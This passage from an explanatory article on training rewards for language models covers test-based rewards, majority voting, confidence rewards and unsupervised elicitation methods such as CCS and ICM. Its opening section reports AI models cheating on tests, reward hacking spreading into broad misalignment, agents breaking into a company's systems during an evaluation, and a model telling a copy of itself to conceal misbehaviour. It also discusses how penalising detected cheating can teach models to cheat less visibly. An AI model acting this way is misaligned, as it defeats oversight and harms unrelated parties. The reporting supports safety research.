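| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, because the model might have solved the task honestly had it tried, while counting it as a success measures skill at breaking tests. Training also requires scoring every output, and the algorithm counts a cheating attempt as a success unless somebody has detected the cheating.

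Researchers at Anthropic (MacDiarmid and colleagues) reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become broadly misaligned, acting against its developers' intentions in matters unrelated to the tests. Zhang suggests that this happens only when the model's actions amount to cheating, and not when ordinary bugs happen to pass the tests, but his experiments did not test this. Cheating can also harm people unconnected with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

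Developers can repair the checker before training begins. They can feed it random or deliberately wrong outputs and see which ones pass. They can also have one model search for exploits while another patches them, until the known ones stop working. Zhang's review of defences includes both methods. Neither can rule out remaining exploits, and repairing the checker after a model has learned to cheat may come too late. In one experiment Zhang cites, switching to an accurate reward cut the rate of hacking to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack.

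Penalizing the cheating that monitors detect is risky because it makes the monitor part of the verifier, so a model can earn the reward by cheating less visibly. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would push the model to hide its intentions. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that testing a finished model cannot show whether training has reduced the cheating or only hidden it, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find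 out.

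## Agreement among a model's own answers as the reward

Unit tests and answer keys come from outside the model, and somebody has to write or find them. When neither is available, developers can use an *intrinsic reward*, which a program computes only from the model's own outputs or confidence. The usual justification for rewarding agreement is that a problem may have many wrong answers but only one right one, so an answer that several samples share is more likely to be right than one that appears only once. That often holds, but a model can also make the same mistake across many samples.

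### Voting on the answer

The best-known method comes from *TTRL* (2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning". It trains a model on the very problems it has to solve, without using their answers:

1. The model samples many answers to a problem, often 64.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each sample and counts how often each one occurs.
3. It treats the commonest answer as correct.
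4. Each sample that matches this answer receives a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.
5. The training algorithm updates the model, which then samples again.

In the first section's example, a model answered 17 × 24 eight times and got the correct answer, 408, twice. Suppose that four of the six wrong samples drop a carry when adding 340 and 68 and give 308 as the answer. Since 308 is the most common answer, it wins the vote. GRPO then gives those four samples a weight of +1 and all the others −1, including the two correct ones. With an answer key, the correct samples would have received +1.73.

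Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the right answer wins outright in about 17% of votes among eight samples, but only in about 4% of votes among 64. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but that answer may be wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that voting discards the information in the other answers. For example, a 33 to 31 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote of 64.

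### Rewarding confidence

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, which an essay or a piece of advice doesn't have. Confidence-based rewards avoid this by using the probabilities that the network computes for each token. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards *self-certainty*, which measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution U that treats all V tokens of the vocabulary alike. For an output of T tokens, with p_t as the distribution from which the model draws token t, the reward is

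(1/T) · Σ KL(U‖p_t), where KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) · Σ log [V · p(j)],

with the second sum running over the vocabulary. A common alternative is negative entropy,

−(1/T) · Σ H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ p(j) · log p(j).

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a single position would score as follows:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | KL(U‖p) | −H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | −1.39 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 | −0.94 |
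| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | −0.17 |

Both rewards rise as the model's next-token probabilities become more concentrated. Other versions use the average log-probability of the chosen tokens or the product of their probabilities. None of these formulas measures whether the output is correct.

### The sharpening effect

By the first section's formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). If a share m of the outputs has the majority answer, voting changes that share to

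m′ = m · e^(1/β) / [m · e^(1/β) + 1 − m].

Each round multiplies the majority answer's odds, m/(1 − m), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer at 60% has odds of 1.5, which rise to 4.1 after one round and 11.1 after two. Its share rises to about 80% and then 92%. The calculation is the same whether the majority is right or wrong, so if the other 40% of outputs had the right answer, their share falls to about 20% and then 8%.

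He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and conclude that repeated rounds lead the model to complete certainty about its first majority answer. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which also amplify whatever the model already prefers. Voting doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs that share the majority answer, so it doesn't favour sound reasoning over a lucky guess.

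The conclusion assumes that developers apply the penalty to each round's divergence from the latest version of the model. If they measured divergence from the original model throughout, the optimum would stay at 80% however long they trained. Real training also takes only a small step towards the optimum in each round, so the figures of 80% and 92% describe the fastest possible pace.

### Early gains and later collapse

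He and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on the true answers on three competition benchmarks. Then benchmark accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They tuned the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples for five intrinsic rewards, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

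The rewards failed in different ways. Voting and self-certainty declined slowly. Multiplying token probabilities led to very short answers, because each added token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, since a model can raise its average confidence by padding the text with phrases it has already written.

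He and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. One of their other models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from written-out reasoning, and its rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout the run. Under the same training, reward accuracy fell to almost zero by step 200 for the plain Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. The starting model matters a great deal, but these runs can't show whether the most robust one would have collapsed later. In a separate test on arithmetic puzzles, rewards from a model's own checks of its solutions held up better than an entropy-based reward.

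The differences between models led He and colleagues to propose a diagnostic called the *model collapse step*, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards match the true ones. In a deliberately fast setting, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers. He and colleagues say the test needs no true answers, but their definition requires comparing the voting rewards with the true ones, so a developer would need at least a small set of checked problems.

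### Small sets of problems

Training on more problems can make the model collapse. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the value after training on 512.

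They then chose 32 problems on which the starting model's vote was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet scores on two other sets of competition problems had improved. They therefore consider voting safe for test-time training on small sets. It is safe for the model's general ability, but the model also became certain of wrong answers to the 32 problems. This matters because in test-time training the user wants correct answers to the same problems the model trains on.

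In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through the training of three models. The models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve another 0.7%, and their accuracy fell on 21.6%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems.

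Lin and colleagues describe these problems as "corrupted from correct to incorrect", but that can't be true of all of them. If the model had got 53.8% of the problems completely wrong, its average could not have exceeded 46.2%. On many of them, it must have lost only part of its accuracy. Still, there was clearly a lot of damage that the average doesn't show. On problems that ended up worse or stayed wrong, the right answer won about 58% of this model's votes at the start of training and almost none in the final third.

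Lin and colleagues track how often the winner of a vote changes from one step to the next, which gives a warning before the damage occurs and requires no true answers. The rate rises and then drops as the votes settle, often on a wrong answer. Their remedy reduces rewards while the winner keeps changing, gives a small reward to well-supported minority answers, and skips many updates once a contested vote has settled. Compared with plain voting, it raised the average score over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

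### The models that gain

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared voting, self-certainty and true answers as rewards across Qwen and Llama models, with 1,024 training problems. Only the mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5-Math models gained from voting, on both mathematics and science problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

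Specialization isn't strictly necessary, however. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, trained three general-purpose models for two passes through about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks:

| Training | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| Entropy reward | 29.2% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
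| Majority vote | 27.8% | 46.4% | 50.2% |
| Two-stage vote | 31.4% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
| True answers | 31.5% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

Voting gave both Qwen3 models most or much of the gain that true answers gave, but it did almost nothing for Llama. It also helped less on hard problems. On the AIME 2024 competition, true answers raised the 8B model from 12.5% to 20.4%, while voting raised it only to 14.4%. Two passes may be too few for a later collapse to appear.

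Du and colleagues devised the two-stage vote. After the first round of samples, they train a temporary copy of the model away from its most probable outputs. The copy then answers the same problem, and the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two rounds. Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% of the first round but only 20% of the second, and the right one gets 40% and 45%. The means are 0.30 and 0.42, so the right answer wins. The method helps only with wrong answers that lose support in the second round. A mistake that the model makes in several ways could survive both rounds.

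Rahman and colleagues also made voting work for a Llama model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Base on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, and voting afterwards produced clear gains. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. They had kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so this success depended partly on an answer key that developers had applied earlier.

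### Gains from random rewards

A rise in scores after voting is good evidence for voting only if uninformative rewards don't also raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in 2025 work by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

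Random rewards may improve Qwen's mathematics because of the way GRPO limits its updates. If each update can change a token's probability by at most 20%, a token at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. Random rewards might therefore strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in program code, which helps Qwen with mathematics. Other researchers calculate that this bias is too small to matter and attribute the improvement to the strength of the starting model.

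*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen had seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also found that the official chat format lowers the Qwen base models' scores, so part of any later gain may just reflect adaptation to the format. In response to the contamination concern, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the model could still have seen the test problems.

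Memorized test problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompt seems to bring out a useful way of answering, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

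These findings weaken a well-known result in favour of voting. *TTRL* reports that a model can end up more accurate than the votes it started from. Its main example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the same model and benchmark on which random rewards worked so well. The accuracy of the model's 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening alone, which makes the model give its majority answer to each problem more often, could not have achieved this because it would leave the majority answers unchanged.

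### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that there was still no formal framework for determining when a model's own labels are reliable. Two papers from October offer partial frameworks, both starting from the fact that training on each problem changes the same network.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that the whole batch affects how a model's answers to a problem change more than that problem alone does. Each training step adds up the *gradients*, the directions in which the rewards push the network's parameters, from dozens or hundreds of problems. In a batch of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong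 for 76. The combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the other problems' gradients outweighed the one from the wrong label.

Whether this reward works depends on how its errors add up. If 100 wrong labels each push the model one unit in unrelated directions, the pushes mostly cancel and their sum is about 10 units long. If they all push in the same direction, the sum is 100 units long. The useful part of the true gradients shares a direction, so it outgrows unrelated errors as the batch gets larger, however many labels are wrong.

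Random errors, the simplest case, slow learning without misdirecting it, as with the noisy verifiers in the previous section. If a program flips each true reward with probability ε below one half, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the update from the true rewards.

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions on a fixed set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means that a reward pushes the model in the same direction as true rewards, and −1 means the opposite direction:

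| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |
| A learned reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |

The 1.01 is an estimate, and sampling error can push it above 1. The length rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones. It made as many mistakes as random flipping, but its mistakes pushed the model towards short answers on every problem. The mistakes made by voting varied from problem to problem, and the cosine for voting was 1 within the margin of error on all five models in the study.

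This also explains how a model can do better than its original votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with voting for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The starting model's vote was wrong on 66 of them, and training corrected 13 of those. Only 4.4% of the right votes became wrong. Lin and colleagues found almost no such learning, but they looked at the model's training problems, where training keeps rewarding a wrong vote.

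Training on true answers still worked better. Over the 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when training used voted answers and to 84.5% when it used true answers. In an earlier comparison, doubling the batch did not close the gap. Across nine steps, the gradient errors in the voting run were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. Their average cosine between steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true gradients.

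### How many problems together cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, asks why He et al. saw collapse only with larger training sets. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, that wouldn't explain this result, or why a model would end up giving the same answer to every problem.

Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers, + and −. The preference for + on each problem is the sum of a parameter of its own and a parameter that all problems share, multiplied by a coupling strength λ. The shared parameter stands for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a liking for a certain number. If the probability of + is p, a vote among three samples pushes the preference by an average of

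F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Suppose half the problems have p = 60% and the other half 40%. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel in the shared parameter. If chance then shifts all the problems slightly towards +, to 62% and 42%, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. They no longer cancel, so the shared parameter moves further towards + and the bias grows. This happens only while the model is undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, the pushes counteract a shared bias.

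Two processes therefore race each other. Each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, so a larger set takes longer to move every problem out of the undecided range. The shared parameter gets a signal from all the problems, and its bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G),

where δ is the size of the initial chance bias and G measures how undecided the model is at the start. In simulations with λ = 0.1, collapse set in at about 189 problems if the model initially gave its preferred answers 54% of the time, at 536 if it gave them 62% of the time, and at 8,740 for 75%. Above 79%, it never happened. In runs that did collapse, the voting reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of chance.

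Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version processed the two halves in both orders and compared the results, which cancels any bias towards one answer. This version never collapsed until Ding added a shared bias back, which is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse.

The quantitative predictions were much weaker. The best method correctly predicted in 71% of cases whether a network would usually collapse, which was no better than always predicting that it would. One configuration that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another arbitrary rule. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the match with He and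 colleagues' threshold of between 128 and 512 problems is only qualitative.

### Whether the two explanations conflict

Ding agrees with Wilson and colleagues that the damage depends on what the errors have in common. In Ding's balanced starting state, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel, much as Wilson and colleagues found for errors in real models. Ding adds that this cancellation can be unstable because each update changes the model that produces the next votes. Wilson and colleagues measured the errors over at most 20 steps, while collapse in He and colleagues' best setting took about 1,000. Early cancellation therefore doesn't rule out a later collapse, and the slight alignment between steps might be the beginning of one.

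Another result from Rahman and colleagues suggests that this feedback matters more than the number of wrong labels. They replaced up to 70% of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answers, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. Those labels stayed fixed during training, whereas labels chosen by vote change as the model does, so a growing bias can produce labels that strengthen it.

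Their practical advice differs. Wilson and colleagues recommend labels from the current model and a steady supply of new, varied problems, since errors can accumulate when a model sees the same ones repeatedly. Ding's theory supports training on small batches of problems in sequence, or starting with those on which the model is already confident, because a shared bias has time to grow while a large set of problems remains undecided. Neither Wilson's group nor Ding has tested their advice in a long training run on a large language model. Measuring how closely the errors align throughout a run that collapses would help decide between them. If the alignment rises before accuracy falls, Ding's mechanism is probably at work in real models too.

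## Logical consistency between claims as evidence of truth

Majority voting compares several answers to one question. True answers to different questions must also be logically consistent with each other. For example, if cats are mammals and have whiskers, then "cats are not mammals" and "no mammal has whiskers" are both false. If a program can find a consistent set of true/false labels, those labels might be correct even though no person supplied them. Developers would most want such a method for questions whose answers people can't judge reliably.

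### Contrast-consistent search

To avoid the errors that models pick up from human text and human ratings, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked inside the model. When a language model processes a text, its network computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Burns and colleagues expected some pattern in the activations to track whether the text is true. They also expected few other patterns to share a property of truth, namely that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), works as follows:

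1. Take a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.
4. Train a small classifier to turn the activations into a probability p that the text is true. The training minimizes the following loss, averaged over all questions:

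[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A classifier could meet this condition by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give the minimum loss of zero.

On ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

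The loss doesn't determine which of a classifier's two verdicts means "true", because swapping all the verdicts of a perfectly consistent classifier leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which requires some correctly labeled claims. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" verdict. If half of all claims are true and the claims are unrelated, "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, so the rarer verdict on such sentences should be "true".

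### Zero loss without any truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has a much bigger gap. Take any yes/no property of the question, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Now set p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is zero too. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains a digit:

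| Question | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Classifier's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

A classifier trained for logical consistency can reach zero loss and still be right only half the time, in which case swapping its verdicts doesn't help. This is possible because the loss compares the two answers to each question but doesn't compare answers to different questions. Twenty questions therefore have 2²⁰ (over a million) sets of answers with zero loss, only one of which is entirely correct.

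The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training finds them. A simple classifier can't represent every property, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the outcome depends on which property is most prominent in the activations. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS classifier's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many runs it separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly.

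Nobody would expect a real dataset to contain such a feature, so other experiments used opinions. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice about the review, CCS mostly learned to predict her opinion. A subtler test used a prompt that described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs then gave Alice's answer for texts about companies and did well on all other topics.

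Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not take negation into account. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, which suggests that the consistency term contributes little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix CCS by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. If the Banana prompts form one cluster and the Shed prompts another, the normalization removes the difference between them.

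More logical rules would rule out the property "contains a digit", which would soon break them, but the beliefs of a political group or a superstitious person can obey the same rules as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a capable model can represent other people's beliefs, because this helps it predict what they write. Burns had suggested that only a few such belief systems would show up, so someone could go through them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be far too many for that.

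### Internal Coherence Maximization

A later method does compare answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. For a dataset D of examples x_i with labels y_i, the score is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

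The sum of the log probabilities measures *mutual predictability*. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −10.5, and at 0.6 it is −51.1. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logical consistency requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The model's concept of harmlessness links honesty with correct code, so the labels false, true, false, true predict each other best.

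Mutual predictability has a trivial solution, which is to label everything "true". Simple logical rules exclude it, for instance that two different answers to a sum can't both be right, or that A can't be better than B and B better than A. The penalty in the score is weak, however. Wen and colleagues usually start with α = 50, and at that setting, raising one label's probability from 50% to 52% is worth about as much as removing a contradictory pair. The search therefore repairs contradictions directly:

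1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually drops.

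Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape from poor early labels. With the published settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop in score 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth. It can also relabel earlier examples.

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to train or prompt Llama 3 models on four tasks. The models had to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is right (GSM8K), whether a claim about a commonly misunderstood subject is true (TruthfulQA), which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote.

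| Task | With reference labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one crowdworker per pair) | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not tested |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on three tasks and beat the crowdworkers on Alpaca, where the standard was the majority judgment of four people. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so their labels would have limited the model. Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed "too good to be true". They repeated the runs after removing the correct labels from the files, and one of the researchers replicated the findings with separate code.

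Wen and colleagues also used this method to build a reward model. The pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the two assistants similar scores on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This comparison depends on a learned judge. When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average, and on two difficult test sets it was the only one clearly better than chance.

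Wen and colleagues designed one test to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". Given only the question of which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. The wanted concept has to be *salient*, meaning that the model readily applies it when given the task. The shop owner's choice between 108 and 110 euros is similar, because making the labels consistent cannot reveal which total she wants.

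*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why salience matters. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to all the labels, so the most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description under that model. The paper calls the process semi-supervised because the model has already learned from pre-training which patterns to expect. It argues that a pretrained model is the best available source of these expectations because it most closely approximates the process that generated its data. However, that process was mostly people writing, so a false belief that many people share can also have a short description.

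### How much of the result survives replication

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of ICM account for its results. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt was enough to close 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Apparently these examples helped mostly by showing the model what kind of task it had. A simple method that fed the model's answers back as examples for the next round, removing contradictions each time, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. ICM's elaborate search therefore seems largely unnecessary on these datasets.

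They could not reproduce ICM itself. With the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. They would have needed correct labels to know when to stop at the peak. Other researchers told them of similar trouble.

A separate problem makes the 90.9% on TruthfulQA poor evidence for the method. Wen and colleagues describe their rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues report that the experiments used the correct labels to define consistency. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question is about the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the dataset includes the answers London,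 Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked false. A model that knows only that London is a capital can label that answer false, and the rule then gives the other three the correct label too.

Training on correct labels also gained about ten percentage points when the dataset grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. The unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while the model's own labels can only bring out what it already knows. They did not test ICM at this size, but the explanation would apply to it too.

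### When something other than truth fits together best

The usual benchmarks may be easier than real uses. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on them. They used the simple feedback method instead of ICM because it takes far less compute and produces similarly accurate labels.

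The first change added a distracting feature to GSM8K. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the methods labeled political statements as factually correct or incorrect. The labels from almost every method matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

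Another dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Because real logs are mostly harmless, Canavan and colleagues made 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 50% is chance. No unsupervised method scored above 75%. A classifier trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, a task unrelated to computer security, reached 87% with the larger of two Llama models. Even a little outside supervision on an easy task can therefore help, although the same classifier reached only 67% with the smaller model.

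They also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims a score near the middle. All the methods without correct labels for these data were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. A method that labels every claim "true" or "false" can't show which claims people reasonably disagree about. This is a concern for *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, in which Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to three benchmarks of moral judgment.

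Canavan and colleagues tried combining many classifiers, mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled examples, and, in fewer tests, the clustering repair for CCS. Some of these helped in some cases, but none helped reliably. They acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic, and the Llama 3.1 models they used date from 2024. More capable models may recognize truth more readily, as ICM's better results with larger models suggest, but they are also better at representing what other people believe. If a method picks the wrong feature on a task where nobody has correct labels, the failure may go unnoticed because the labels are still consistent with one another.

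### When coherence makes a story more probable

Philosophers have long debated whether coherence is evidence of truth. According to the coherence theory of justification, people have reason to believe a set of claims because the claims support one another. The standard objection is that many incompatible sets can be equally coherent. A carefully plotted novel is more coherent than most people's memories of last year, but a second novel could be just as coherent and contradict it throughout. CCS has the same problem, since about a million different sets of answers to twenty questions would satisfy its consistency test perfectly.

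Detectives and historians rightly take it seriously when separate reports fit together. Bovens and Hartmann explain when this is reasonable in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003). In their example, one witness to a murder says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story is convincing only if the witnesses are independent. They are not independent if they agreed on the story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

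The witnesses must also be *partly reliable*. Let p be the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is true, q the probability that she reports it if it is false, and x = q/p. Let a₀ be the probability, before any reports, that all three claims are true, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ the probabilities that exactly one, two or three are false. After three independent witnesses have each reported one claim, the probability that all three claims are true is

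a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Suppose a₀ is 12.5%. If the claims are unrelated and each has an even chance, a₁ and a₂ are 37.5% and a₃ is 12.5%. If the claims stand or fall together, a₁ and a₂ are zero and a₃ is 87.5%. The formula then gives:

| Witnesses | Unrelated claims | Claims that stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Never report a falsehood (x = 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as likely to report a truth (x = 0.5) | 30% | 53% |
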